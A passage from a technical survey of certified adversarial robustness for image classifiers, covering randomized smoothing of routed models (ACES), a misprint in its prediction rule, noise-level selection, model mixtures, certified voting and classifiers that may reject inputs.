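Suppose σ = 0.5, the selector chooses the certification network with pS = 0.90, and that network returns "cat" with pA = 0.99. The selector's radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64, and the label's radius is 0.5 × 2.33 = 1.16. ACES certifies "cat" up to the smaller radius, 0.64. For perturbations of size between 0.64 and 1.16, the certification network would still return "cat", but the selector might send the image to the core network, which has no certificate.

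Now suppose the selector chooses the certification network for only 50,200 of the 100,000 copies. The lower limit pS is then about 0.497, so the sample is not enough to determine which component the smoothed selector chooses. If the core network also returns "cat", the choice doesn't affect the label at x, and CERTIFY returns "cat" without a certificate. If the core network returns another label, CERTIFY abstains.

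The printed algorithm draws separate noisy copies for the selector and the certification network. With the entropy rule, one run of the certification network gives both a label and an entropy, so the same copies can be used for both counts. This halves the computation and does not affect the guarantee, as the proof below shows.

### Why the certificate is valid

Horváth and colleagues prove (Theorem B.1) that if CERTIFY returns a label and a radius R for an input x, then, with confidence at least 1 − α, ACES returns that label for every input within distance R of x.

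The guesses ŝ and c come from separate samples, so they do not bias the limits pS and pA. Each limit is too high with probability at most α/2, so the chance that at least one is too high is at most α, whether or not the two errors are independent. It remains to show that the output is right whenever both limits hold.

- Suppose CERTIFY returns c with a positive radius R. By the smoothing theorem, S̄ chooses the certification network at every point closer to x than σ·Φ⁻¹(pS), and F̄1 returns c at every point closer than σ·Φ⁻¹(pA). Since Φ⁻¹ is increasing, R is the smaller of these distances. At any point closer than R, both statements hold, so ACES returns c.
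- Suppose CERTIFY returns the core network's label because ŝ is the core network. The limit pS shows that S̄(x) = 0, so ACES returns F2(x). The procedure computes F2(x) exactly and claims nothing about other points.
- Suppose CERTIFY returns c because the two components agree. Both F̄1(x) and F2(x) equal c, so ACES returns c at x whichever component S̄ chooses.

An abstention makes no claim, so this completes the proof. (The theorem as printed includes points at distance exactly R, but the smoothing theorem covers only closer points.)

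Requiring a constant choice costs ACES nothing compared with the general rule for reachable components, because its core network has no certificate.

The theorem describes the exact majority votes, which a deployed system can only estimate. In the example, the selector's guaranteed share of votes falls from 90% at x to about 53% at a distance of 0.6. The system would almost certainly detect this majority with 100,000 sampled copies, but usually not with 1,000. An attacker who stays inside the certified ball may therefore make the system abstain, but can only rarely make it return a different label.

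### An error in the prediction algorithm

When a user needs a label but no radius, Horváth and colleagues offer a procedure called PREDICT that takes less computation. It draws one set of noisy copies and tests whether each vote is too one-sided to be due to chance. A vote passes if the probability that a fair coin would produce at least as many votes for the winner is at most α/2.

Let n1 be the number of votes for the certification network and n0 the number for the core network. The paper prints the condition for returning the core network's label as

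n0 > n1 **or** the vote for the core network passes the test

The printed rule uses "or" between the condition n0 > n1 and the test, but the guarantee requires "and". With "or", the test has no effect, because a vote can pass it only if n0 is greater than n1. The printed rule therefore returns the core network's label after any majority, even 50,001 votes to 49,999. With "and", the core network would need about 50,520 of the 100,000 votes.

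Suppose the selector votes for the core network on 49.9% of all possible noisy copies, so the correct choice is the certification network. The printed rule would still choose the core network about 26% of the time, instead of at most 0.05%. When it does and the two networks disagree, the returned label is wrong.

This may just be a misprint, since CERTIFY correctly uses "and" at the same point. It probably has little effect on the reported accuracies, because Horváth and colleagues found that the selector was undecided on very few images. But the claimed error limit does not hold for PREDICT as printed, so anyone who implements it from the paper should correct this.

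### Results on ImageNet

The main experiment uses the entropy rule with σ = 0.5, an EfficientNet-B7 as the core network and a ResNet50 as the certification network. Horváth and colleagues tested 500 images, every hundredth in the test set, with 100,000 noisy copies of each. The last two columns give the certified selection rate, which is the share of images for which the selector's choice of the certification network is certified at the stated radius.

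| θ | Natural accuracy | Certified accuracy, radius 0.5 | Certified accuracy, radius 1.0 | Selection rate, radius 0 | Selection rate, radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 83.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.1 | 80.0% | 32.6% | 28.2% | 45.0% | 31.8% |
| 0.2 | 75.4% | 41.2% | 35.8% | 63.8% | 47.8% |
| 0.3 | 68.8% | 44.4% | 39.2% | 78.0% | 62.8% |
| 0.6 | 57.2% | 48.8% | 42.0% | 99.8% | 97.4% |
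| 1.0 | 57.2% | 48.8% | 42.2% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

At θ = 0.1, the selector's choice is certified at radius 1.0 for 31.8% of the images, and nearly nine in ten of these also have a correct, certified label. At θ = 1.0, the selector sends every image to the certification network, and only 42.2% of the images have a correct, certified label. Low entropy under noise is therefore a good sign that an image is certifiable.

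The selector also misses some certifiable images. Lowering θ from 1.0 to 0.1 reduces certified accuracy at radius 1.0 by 14 percentage points. The selector sends some of the missed images to the core network. It sends others to the certification network, but with too small a majority to certify the choice at that radius.

With 500 images, the sampling error on a figure such as 28.2% is about 4 percentage points either way. The paper's certified accuracy at radius 0 also includes the core network's correct answers, which have no certificate. At θ = 0.1, certified accuracy is 80.0% at radius 0 and 33.6% at radius 0.25.

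For most images, almost all the noisy copies led to the same choice, so the selector's radius was the largest that the sample size allowed. ACES uses the smaller of the selector's radius and the certification network's radius, so a small selector radius would reduce the certified radius even when the certification network's was large.

### Noise level, threshold and training

The noise level determines whether ACES issues many small certificates or fewer large ones. The table compares three settings with a natural accuracy of about 80%.

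| σ | θ | Natural accuracy | Average certified radius | Certified, radius 0.5 | Certified, radius 1.0 | Certified, radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 80.4% | 0.390 | 41.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 80.0% | 0.530 | 32.6% | 28.2% | 0.0% |
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 81.8% | 0.559 | 22.2% | 19.2% | 13.2% |

The setting with the most noise has the highest average certified radius but the fewest images certified at radius 0.5. The average alone can be misleading, because a few large radii can outweigh many small ones. Horváth and colleagues use this average in their main comparison of ACES with single smoothed models, in which ACES gains 15.8 percentage points of natural accuracy.

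The zeros in the table occur because the sample size limits the certified radius to about 0.95 at σ = 0.25 and 1.89 at σ = 0.5.

Splitting α between the selector and the certification network reduces the average certified radius only slightly. When Horváth and colleagues set θ = 1.0, so that ACES always used the certification network, the radius was 0.800 at σ = 0.5, compared with 0.806 for the network alone. At σ = 1.0 it was 0.997, compared with 1.023.

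A threshold that suits one certification network may not suit another. The networks above were trained with Consistency, a method that rewards similar predictions on different noisy copies of an image. With σ = 0.5 and θ = 0.1, a network trained on noisy images without this reward gave 82.4% natural accuracy and 20.0% certified accuracy at radius 1.0, compared with 80.0% and 28.2% for Consistency. Raising θ to 0.2 for the network trained without the reward gave 78.6% and 28.6%, close to the Consistency result. Most of the difference at θ = 0.1 therefore comes from how often each network's entropy falls below 0.1.

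Certification and prediction took 23.8 hours for 500 ImageNet images on one RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, or nearly three minutes per image, and 10.8 hours for 500 CIFAR-10 images. These times cover more than 100 values of the threshold θ, because changing θ requires no new runs of the networks. One can store the label and entropy of every noisy copy and recount them for each threshold. For comparison, *RRISE* (2026) cites about 110 seconds to certify one image with a single smoothed classifier on the same type of card.

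### Why entropy works better here

Horváth and colleagues compared the entropy rule with a separate selector network, which was the better choice in the deterministic setting. To train the selector network, they made 1,000 noisy copies of each training image. They labeled the image 1 if the certification network classified at least a fraction η of the copies correctly, and 0 otherwise. They tried η = 0.5 and 0.95, and gave the selector the same architecture and training method as the certification network. The comparison used CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, and the table shows settings with similar natural accuracy.

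| Selector | θ | Natural accuracy | Certified accuracy, radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.3 | 94.6% | 29.6% |
| Network, η = 0.95 | 0.4 | 95.4% | 17.0% |
| Network, η = 0.5 | 0.1 | 95.2% | 14.2% |
| Entropy | 0.4 | 90.4% | 35.8% |
| Network, η = 0.95 | 0.6 | 87.4% | 30.0% |
| Network, η = 0.5 | 0.2 | 87.2% | 31.0% |

In the lower half of the table, the entropy rule is better on both measures.

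Horváth and colleagues do not explain the reversal, but smoothing removes two likely disadvantages of the entropy rule. Smoothing only counts how often the entropy is below θ, so loose bounds on the logits no longer matter. The rule also works on the certification network without the additional entropy loss.

The selector network may also have had poor training labels. The certification network had already learned from the training images, so it probably classified noisy copies of them correctly more often than noisy copies of new images. With η = 0.5, most labels would then be 1. The results fit this explanation, since ACES had the same accuracy as the certification network alone at every tested threshold from 0.3 upwards. Better labels might narrow the gap. The experiment covers only one dataset, one noise level and one training method.

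### Smoothing the whole routed model

The smoothing theorem of Cohen and colleagues assumes nothing about the inside of the base classifier, so it also applies to the routed model as a whole. For each noisy copy of the input, the selector chooses a component and that component returns a label. The smoothed model then takes a majority vote over these labels. The selector may choose different components for different copies, but the certificate already accounts for this because the selector is part of the base classifier.

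The share of votes for a class c is

pA = P(S chooses F1 and F1 returns c) + P(S chooses F2 and F2 returns c)

where the probabilities are over the noise. Suppose σ = 0.5 and the selector chooses F1 for 60% of the noisy copies. F1 returns "cat" on 95% of its copies, and F2 on 90% of its own. Then pA = 0.57 + 0.36 = 0.93, and the certified radius is 0.74. ACES would certify at most 0.13 here, because the selector's majority is only 60%.

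However, the core network must now classify noisy images, and a network trained without noise can do this badly. Horváth and colleagues smoothed such a network, a ResNet110 trained on CIFAR-10, and it classified 13.0% of the images correctly at σ = 0.25 and 11.0% at σ = 0.5, about as many as random guessing would. If F2 in the example returned "cat" on only 10% of its copies, pA would fall to 0.61 and the radius to 0.14.

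The loss of natural accuracy is worse. ACES uses the core network for images that the certification network is likely to misclassify, and smoothing the whole model makes the core network unreliable on those images. Training the core network on noise would help, but it would also reduce the accuracy that made the network useful.

Another option, called denoised smoothing, is to remove the noise before classification. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) describes this technique and uses a diffusion model as the denoiser. The theorem still applies because the denoiser is part of the base classifier. With denoising, the vote can use a core network trained on clean images, although the denoiser cannot restore details hidden by the noise.

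Smoothing the whole model also takes a lot of computation when the core network is large, because the core network runs once for every noisy copy the selector sends to it, rather than once per image.

### Combining two noisy steps

*Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (Lyu and colleagues, 2024) certifies procedures with several noisy steps, where each step can depend on the results of earlier ones. In a router, the selector could use a copy of the input x with noise σ1 to choose a component, which would then classify a second copy with noise σ2. The router would repeat both steps many times and take the majority vote over the final labels.

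The certificate is the usual one, with the noise levels combined as

1/σ² = 1/σ1² + 1/σ2²

With σ1 = σ2 = 0.5, the combined σ is 0.354. If 99% of the votes are for "cat", the certified radius is 0.354 × 2.33 = 0.82, compared with 1.16 for a single step with σ = 0.5. To keep a combined σ of 0.5, each step would need σ = 0.71.

The combined σ is smaller because two noisy copies give more information about x than one. The least noisy weighted average of the copies has the noise level in the formula, so two copies with noise 0.5 each are as informative about x as one copy with noise 0.354.

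For this simple router, the formula follows from the ordinary smoothing theorem. Divide the first copy by σ1 and the second by σ2, then join them into one long vector. Every coordinate now has noise of standard deviation 1. A perturbation of length r moves the first part by r/σ1 and the second by r/σ2, so it moves the whole vector by

r·√(1/σ1² + 1/σ2²)

The final label is a function of this vector, so the majority is safe as long as this distance is less than Φ⁻¹(pA).

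Lyu and colleagues prove the same result for more general steps, where earlier results can determine what the next step measures. They use differential privacy, a theory for bounding how much the output of a noisy procedure can reveal about its input. They treat a perturbation of length r like a small change in private data and use the theory's composition rule to add up the effects of the steps. The adaptive procedure certifies as large a radius as a single step at the combined noise level.

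In the two-step method, the noise in the selector's copy and the noise in the classifier's copy affect the same vote, so the perturbation's effects on both copies add up. ACES avoids this because it completes each vote separately. The selector's vote is certified if r/σ1 < Φ⁻¹(pS), and the label's vote if r/σ2 < Φ⁻¹(pA). Each condition guarantees one majority throughout a ball around x, and both majorities hold in the smaller of the two balls.

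The disadvantage of separate votes is that each needs a clear majority. If the selector's votes split 60 to 40, ACES can certify only a small radius, even if both components return "cat" on almost every noisy copy. The two-step method counts only the final labels, so a split selector vote doesn't reduce the radius when the components agree. But every component still has to work on noisy inputs, as it does when the whole model is smoothed.

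*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) applies the composition rule to a diffusion model, which starts from pure noise and reconstructs the image in many guided steps. It also uses privacy filters, which let the privacy guarantee of each step depend on earlier results, as long as the total privacy loss stays below a limit set in advance.

### Choosing the noise level for each input

A larger noise level σ allows larger certificates but causes more mistakes. The best σ differs between images, which is a reason to choose it separately for each one with a rule σ(x). This rule is itself a selector, because each noise level gives a different smoothed classifier, and an attacker who changes x can change which classifier is used.

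A small example shows how the certificates can fail. Suppose inputs are numbers, and the base classifier returns "dog" between −0.3 and 0.3 and "cat" everywhere else. The rule sets σ to 0.1 for inputs below 0.05 and to 1 for all other inputs.

| Input | Noise level | Majority label | Share of votes | Claimed radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | dog | 99.7% | 0.28 |
| 0.05 | 1 | cat | 76.5% | 0.72 |

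The two inputs are only 0.05 apart, well inside the radius claimed for each, yet their labels differ. Each certificate is correct for a classifier that uses one noise level everywhere but not for the model with the rule, and cascades are unsound because of the same contradiction.

Alfarra and colleagues proposed input-dependent noise in *Data dependent randomized smoothing* (2020). Horváth and colleagues say such methods often sacrifice statistical soundness, citing a 2021 analysis by Súkeník and colleagues.

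According to Sun and colleagues, Alfarra and colleagues divide the input space into regions and assign one noise level, σ, to each. The system stores these regions in memory as inputs arrive, so an attacker cannot change σ within a region. But the noise level for an image depends on which images came before it, and the system cannot process images in parallel.

Súkeník and colleagues derived valid certificates for a noise level σ that varies from point to point. According to Sun and colleagues, these certificates severely limit how much σ can adapt to the input.

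### Certifying the choice of noise level

Dual Randomized Smoothing certifies the choice instead. Sun and colleagues train a network to choose σ from a short list, then smooth that network with a fixed noise level σe. If the smoothed choice is constant within Rσ of x, and the classifier with the chosen σ keeps its label within Rc, the whole model keeps its label within

min(Rσ, Rc)

Sun and colleagues prove this using Lipschitz continuity, but it also follows from the rule for reachable components, because only one smoothed classifier is reachable within Rσ. How σ behaves beyond Rσ does not affect the result.

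They allow an error probability of α/2 for each vote, as in ACES, and note that the proof permits correlated noise samples. They also set σe at least as high as the largest σ on the list, because a smaller σe would tightly limit the selector's certified radius, and therefore the model's.

The selector's training labels come from certifying each training image at every noise level σ on the list and recording the level that gives the largest radius. Each radius estimate uses only 100 noisy copies of the image. Errors in these estimates can make the selector choose a poor σ, but they cannot produce a false certificate, because the final certification does not use the labels.

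At radii of 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0 on CIFAR-10, Sun and colleagues report relative improvements of 15.6%, 20.0% and 15.7% over earlier methods with input-dependent noise. Their method takes about 60% more computation at prediction time than ordinary smoothing. Sun and colleagues also show that the selector can route between existing smoothed classifiers, each trained for a different noise level. Unlike ACES, such a model has no uncertified core network, so no image loses its certificate merely because the selector chose a particular component.

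When the list contains several noise levels, the certificate can often be larger than min(Rσ, Rc). If the selector's most frequent choice has a vote share of at least p, and option j has a share of at most q, the smoothing theorem shows that the selector cannot choose j within

(σe/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q))

This is the entry radius of component j. Suppose σe = 1, and the selector's votes are 70% for σ = 0.25, 25% for σ = 0.5 and 5% for σ = 1. Sun and colleagues' certificate guarantees that the selector's choice is constant up to a radius of 0.52. The entry radii of the other two options are 0.60 and 1.08. If the classifiers with σ = 0.25 and σ = 0.5 both return "cat", with certified radii of 0.8 and 0.9, the general rule certifies "cat" up to 0.8, since the third option cannot be selected within that distance. The general rule requires sampling an additional classifier and dividing α among five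 confidence limits instead of two.

### Learned parts that only affect the cost

Some learned parts that react to the input don't need a certificate. Cullen, Montague and Rubinstein (2026) use a small network to reduce the number of noisy copies that smoothing needs (*Halt Fast! Early Stopping for Certified Robustness*). The network predicts what the votes for an image will look like, and a sequential test uses this prediction to finish sooner. They report a 20-fold reduction in noisy copies with similar certification performance.

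The test uses an E-process, which works like a series of bets against the claim to be disproved. For example, the claim might be that at most half of all noisy copies vote for "cat". The bettor starts with 1 unit of money. If the bettor expects 95% of the copies to vote for "cat", each such vote multiplies the money by 0.95/0.5 = 1.9, and every other vote multiplies it by 0.05/0.5 = 0.1. The average multiplier is 1 if exactly half of the copies vote for "cat", and less than 1 if fewer do. So if the claim is true, the money doesn't tend to grow, and its chance of ever reaching 2,000 units is at most 1 in 2,000. The test can therefore reject the claim once the money reaches 2,000 units, with an error probability of at most 0.0005.

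If the prediction network predicts that 95% of the votes will be for "cat", twelve "cat" votes in a row are enough. If it makes a poor prediction of 55%, each vote multiplies the money by only 1.1, so it takes 80 in a row. The error probability is 0.0005 in both cases. An attacker who misleads the prediction network can therefore slow certification or leave it inconclusive, but cannot make a false certificate more likely. By contrast, an attacker who misleads an uncertified selector can change the label.

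This guarantee holds no matter when sampling stops, so a system can check the result after every sample and draw more samples for images where a mistake would be serious. The standard method requires a fixed sample size, and stopping early because the votes look favourable would invalidate its confidence limit. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) also studies how to use fewer samples to decide whether a prediction is robust at a given radius. It describes a trade-off between the number of samples, the chance of a false certificate and the chance of missing a valid one.

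*RRISE* trains a surrogate model to estimate the radius, which avoids most of the sampling for each image. The surrogate could overestimate the radius, so a certificate based on its estimate would need a separate guarantee against such errors.

Early stopping would suit ACES particularly well. At θ = 0.1, 55% of the ImageNet images did not go to the certification network, and most of these went to the core network. The radius is 0 for an image that goes to the core network, so CERTIFY only has to establish that the selector sends most noisy copies there. If the selector sends every sampled copy there, a sequential test that starts with a good expectation of the result can establish this with twelve copies instead of 100,000.

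## Which guarantees hold even if the selector is flipped?

The certificates so far require either that the selector's choice stay constant or that all reachable components agree. Neither condition can be guaranteed when an attacker can switch the selector to an uncertified core network. Some designs still give a guarantee in that case because they limit how far one component can move the output or let the model refuse to answer.

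### Averaging the components

Instead of choosing between an accurate model and a robust one, a classifier can average their class probabilities and return the class with the highest score in

(1 − a)·g(x) + a·r(x)

Here g(x) and r(x) are the class probabilities from the accurate model and the robust model, and the weight a lies between 0 and 1. A selector that switches between the two models is the special case in which a is always 0 or 1.

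Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, proved that this mixture can keep r's robustness even if g has none. Let y be the class that r predicts at x. Suppose that, everywhere in the perturbation ball, r's probability for y exceeds its probability for every other class by at least m. At any point of the ball, the mixture's lead for y over another class i is

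(1 − a)·(g_y − g_i) + a·(r_y − r_i)

At worst, an attacker makes g certain of class i, so the first difference is −1. The second difference is at least m. The lead is therefore at least a·m − (1 − a), which is positive if

m > (1 − a)/a

With a = 0.8, r needs a margin above 0.25. Suppose g returns "dog" with probability 1. If r gives "cat" 0.65 and "dog" 0.35, the mixture scores 0.52 for "cat" and 0.48 for "dog", so the label stays "cat". If r gives 0.60 and 0.40, the scores are 0.48 and 0.52, and the label changes to "dog". The second case shows that no smaller margin would be enough without some assumption about g.

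The proof requires the mixture to average probabilities. If the mixture averaged logits instead, an attacker might raise one of g's logits without limit, and no margin in r would be large enough to guarantee the prediction.

### A weight that depends on the input

The weight a can also vary with the input, which lets the attacker manipulate it too. The required margin (1 − a)/a grows as a falls, so the worst case is the smallest weight in the ball.

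| Smallest weight a | Margin that r needs |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | above 0.11 |
| 0.8 | above 0.25 |
| 0.6 | above 0.67 |
| 0.5 | above 1, which is impossible |

If the attacker can only move the weight a between 0.8 and 1, a margin above 0.25 protects the label. If a can fall to 0.5 or lower, there is no guarantee, because the margin would have to exceed 1 and two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1.

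Bai and colleagues mention that a lower limit on a restores the certificate. One way to build this limit into the model is to have a network compute a score s(x) between 0 and 1 and set a = 0.8 + 0.2·s(x), which is always at least 0.8. Bound propagation can instead find a lower limit on a for one ball at a time. If the bounds show that a stays above 0.87 around a particular image, r only needs a margin of about 0.15 there.

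### Which mistakes the accurate model can correct

The condition that protects r's label, a margin above (1 − a)/a, also prevents g from correcting the label when r is wrong and g is right. Every certified label is therefore r's label, and the mixture gains natural accuracy only on images where r's margin does not exceed this threshold.

Robust models tend to be unsure in the right places. For a robust ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Bai and colleagues measured the gap between the two highest probabilities. The median was 0.933 for correct predictions under attack, but 0.378 for wrong predictions on unaltered images. With a = 0.8, g cannot overrule r when the gap is above 0.25, so more than half of r's mistakes on unaltered images remain. Lowering a to 0.7 raises this limit to 0.43 and lets g correct more of them, but certificates then need a margin above 0.43 too. (The gap under attack is only an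 estimate of the margin.)

*MixedNUTS* (2024) builds on the same difference in confidence by adjusting the models' confidence before mixing them, without further training. This can work because the certificate depends on r's probabilities as well as its labels. For example, multiplying r's logits by a large number pushes nearly all its margins towards 1. The mixture could then certify almost everything r can, but g could correct almost nothing.

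### Certified radii for the mixture

The mixture's certificate requires a margin over the whole ball, which most certifiers do not report. Bai and colleagues derive it in two ways. If r's probabilities for y and i have Lipschitz constants L_y and L_i, the certified radius is the smallest value, over all other classes i, of

(r_y(x) − r_i(x) − (1 − a)/a) / (L_y + L_i)

If r is a smoothed classifier whose probabilities are averages over Gaussian noise, a tighter formula applies:

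(σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(a·p₁) − Φ⁻¹(a·p₂ + 1 − a))

where p₁ and p₂ are the two highest averages. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.95 and p₂ = 0.05, r alone has a certified radius of 0.82. In a mixture with a = 0.8, the radius falls to 0.35, and the Lipschitz formula gives only 0.20. Even if p₁ were 1, the mixture's radius could not exceed σ·Φ⁻¹(a), which is 0.42 here.

Bai and colleagues tested both formulas on CIFAR-10 with a fixed weight. They used a ResNet-152 with 98.50% natural accuracy for g and a smoothed classifier for r. They compared the mixture with a single smoothed classifier that used less noise and had the same natural accuracy. Under the Lipschitz formula, the mixture certified more images at large radii but fewer at small ones. The tighter formula increased the radii for both, but Bai and colleagues report that the single classifier could then certify more images. The mixture's advantage may therefore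 come partly from the looser bound.

They suggest that smoothed classifiers are poorly suited to mixing because their correct predictions often have low confidence under large perturbations. They also treat the average over 10,000 noisy copies as the exact probability, without the allowance for sampling error that a strict certificate requires.

### Adaptive smoothing under attack

The main system that Bai and colleagues propose, adaptive smoothing, chooses a for each input with a mixing network, a modified ResNet-18 that reads intermediate features from both models and returns a value between 0 and 1. The network's design comes from a detector of adversarial examples. Its similar task is to favour g on unaltered images and r on images altered to fool g.

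Training leaves g and r unchanged and uses both unaltered and attacked images. r classified 93.01% of attacked training images correctly but only 45.55% of attacked test images, so a network trained only to reduce the mixture's error would give r too much weight. Bai and colleagues add a second loss term that gives the network a target of 0 or 1 for each image, depending on whether g or r should have priority.

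They also prove that some function a(x) would make the mixture correct whenever either model is correct, provided that the balls around differently labelled images do not overlap. The margin certificate would not cover that function, because it switches between 0 and 1. The certificate also does not cover the trained mixing network unless one raises the network's minimum above 0.5.

The results for adaptive smoothing are therefore empirical. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks. For the mixtures, the attack includes an extra term meant to reduce *a*.

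| Dataset | Model | Natural accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | accurate model | 95.28% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10 | robust model | 84.92% | 53.09% |
| CIFAR-10 | mixture | 91.51% | 42.66% |
| CIFAR-100 | accurate model | 91.38% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-100 | robust model | 69.17% | 36.98% |
| CIFAR-100 | mixture | 80.90% | 32.80% |

With stronger models, the mixture reached 85.21% natural accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 38.72% under AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. Compared with its robust model, its accuracy was about ten percentage points higher on natural inputs and about four points lower under attack.

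These figures depend on the attacks used to train the mixing network. On CIFAR-100, a network trained on attacks that ignored its gradient gave 40.04% accuracy under the same kind of attack, but only 23.54% under AutoAttack. A future attack might reduce the figures in the table in the same way.

### Voting with certified and uncertified votes

Weighted voting removes the selector. Every component classifies every input, and the label with the most weighted votes wins. The weights are fixed and add up to 1.

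In the certificate that Mangal and colleagues define, a certified vote comes from a component that has a certificate at x for the stated radius. The winning label y has a certificate if, for every other label j,

certified votes for y > all uncertified votes + certified votes for j

The proof counts votes at an arbitrary point x′ in the ball. Every component with a certificate at x returns the same label at x′ as at x, so y keeps at least its certified votes. In the worst case, every component without a certificate switches to j, including those that voted for y at x. Label j then has all the uncertified votes plus its own certified votes, which is still fewer votes than y has.

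Suppose five components have equal weights. Three vote for "cat" with certificates, one votes for "dog" with a certificate, and one has no certificate. An attacker can give "dog" at most two votes, so "cat" still wins. Unlike the rule for reachable components, this certificate can hold even when a component disagrees.

Voting can certify more images than any of its components. In an example from Mangal and colleagues, each of three components correctly certifies 50 of 100 images:

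| Images | F0 | F1 | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 25 | certified | no certificate | certified |
| 26 to 50 | certified | certified | no certificate |
| 51 to 75 | no certificate | certified | certified |
| 76 to 100 | no certificate | no certificate | no certificate |

Each of the first 75 images has two certified votes for the correct label, which outweigh the remaining vote, so voting has a certified accuracy of 75%. Three equally weighted components with 50% certified accuracy each cannot do better, because they supply 150 correct certified votes in total and each image needs two. If all three certified the same 50 images, voting would certify only those 50. If each certified a different third of the images, voting could not certify any.

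### Voting on real data

Mangal and colleagues first tried voting with the networks from the published cascades, in which Wong and colleagues had trained each later network on the examples that earlier ones could not certify. They then trained three networks per setting on the full training set, with only random differences between them. They tested equal voting weights and weights learned to increase certified accuracy. The table gives certified accuracy for some of the small networks.

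| Dataset and radius | Training data | Best single network | Equal weights | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞, 0.1 (exact bounds) | leftovers | 95.54% | 0.01% | 95.54% |
| MNIST, ℓ∞, 0.1 (exact bounds) | full set | 95.61% | 95.56% | 95.54% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 2/255 | leftovers | 46.43% | 18.58% | 46.43% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 2/255 | full set | 46.43% | 43.48% | 42.35% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 36/255 | leftovers | 46.05% | 11.47% | 46.05% |
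| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 36/255 | full set | 46.05% | 37.07% | 42.12% |

Networks trained on leftover images certify different images, so they rarely produce two certified votes for the same label. The learned weights usually put almost all the weight on one network, so the vote matched that network's output. Networks trained on the full set overlapped too much in the images they certified for combining them to help.

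Neither kind of vote had higher certified accuracy than the best single network in any of the 23 settings that Mangal and colleagues tested. They say that learned weights at least make the vote no worse than this network, but it was worse in four settings. The components in these experiments were not trained to overlap in the way the example requires, which they leave to future work.

When there are only two components, voting also leaves an uncertified core network with no effect, because a certificate requires the certification network to have more than half the weight, and it then wins every vote. Mixing avoids this by using r's confidence as well as its label, so g can still decide when r is unsure.

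### Allowing the model to reject an input

A weaker guarantee requires that, at every point of the ball, the model either returns the correct label or rejects the input, giving no label. At x itself it must return the correct label, because otherwise a model that rejected every input would satisfy the guarantee.

A routed model can provide this without a certificate for its selector. Suppose ACES rejected an image whenever the selector chose the core network. If the certification network has a certificate for "cat", the output anywhere in the certified ball is "cat" or a rejection, whatever the selector does. In the earlier smoothing example, the selector's radius was 0.64 and the label's was 1.16. The modified model would return "cat" up to 0.64, and either "cat" or a rejection from there up to 1.16, but it would lose every correct answer that the core network gives.

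Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter (2021), in *Provably robust classification of adversarial examples with detection*, instead train one network to classify and reject. They add a rejection class to the ordinary classes, and the network rejects an input when this class has the highest score. Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes*, write the condition for a certificate against a wrong class k as

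the minimum over the ball of max(z_y − z_k, z_rej − z_k) ≥ 0

where z_y, z_k and z_rej are the scores of the correct class, the wrong class and the rejection class. At every point, k must fail to beat at least one of the other two. The network may change from answering to rejecting anywhere in the ball.

Separate lower bounds on z_y − z_k and z_rej − z_k can fail to show that k never wins. Suppose that over the ball z_y − z_k = 0.2 + t and z_rej − z_k = 0.2 − t, with t between −1 and 1. Each difference can fall to −0.8, but their average is always 0.2. The larger difference is therefore always at least 0.2, so k never wins. With interval bounds, a certifier can calculate such an average directly from the weights of the last layer, where t cancels.

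Training combines three losses. The first is the ordinary loss on unaltered images, and the second is the worst-case loss for the correct class. The third is also a worst case over perturbations, but it uses the loss for the correct class or the rejection class, whichever is smaller for each perturbed image. The network can therefore reduce the third loss by rejecting perturbed images it cannot classify.

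Sheikholeslami and colleagues report that, on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, their network classified 44.4% of unaltered images correctly and had the weaker guarantee on more than 36.37%. At radius 16/255, these shares were 33.6% and 32.1%.

Baharlouei and colleagues use several rejection classes because one may not capture every kind of perturbed image. Most of these classes go unused unless training includes an extra term. With that term, Baharlouei and colleagues report that certified accuracy improves by more than 5% on CIFAR-10 and 2% on MNIST over a single rejection class.

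### Forcing the model to reject

An attacker who cannot produce a wrong label may still be able to make the model reject every image. The damage depends on what happens to the rejected images. If a person examines them, the attacker can overload that person. If a second classifier labels them, rejection is another routing decision, and the attacker can look for mistakes in the second classifier. The guarantee therefore holds only if no uncertified component labels the rejected images.

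*Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) accounts for this by assigning each rejection a loss that depends on the size of the perturbation. An attacker can cause a wrong label or a rejection, whichever does more damage. For example, rejecting an image might carry the full loss if the image was changed by at most 2/255 and no loss if it was changed by more. The model would then need to return the correct label for changes up to 2/255, but for larger changes it could either return the correct label or reject.

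Rejection can also affect people who are not attacking the model. *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017) describes a certified classifier that detects every adversarial example within its radius but may also flag unaltered inputs. *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (2021) proves that there is a trade-off between ordinary performance and robustness no matter how the model chooses which inputs to reject.

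### From rejection to classification at half the radius

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that the weaker guarantee, "correct or rejected", is not much easier to achieve than robust classification without rejection. Given a model with this guarantee at radius ε, he constructs a classifier that never rejects and is robust at radius ε/2, with an error rate no higher than the original model's.

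For a possibly perturbed input z, the new classifier works as follows:

1. Run the original model on z. If it returns a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects z, search for any point within ε/2 of z that the model accepts, and return the label there.
3. If there is no such point, return a random label.

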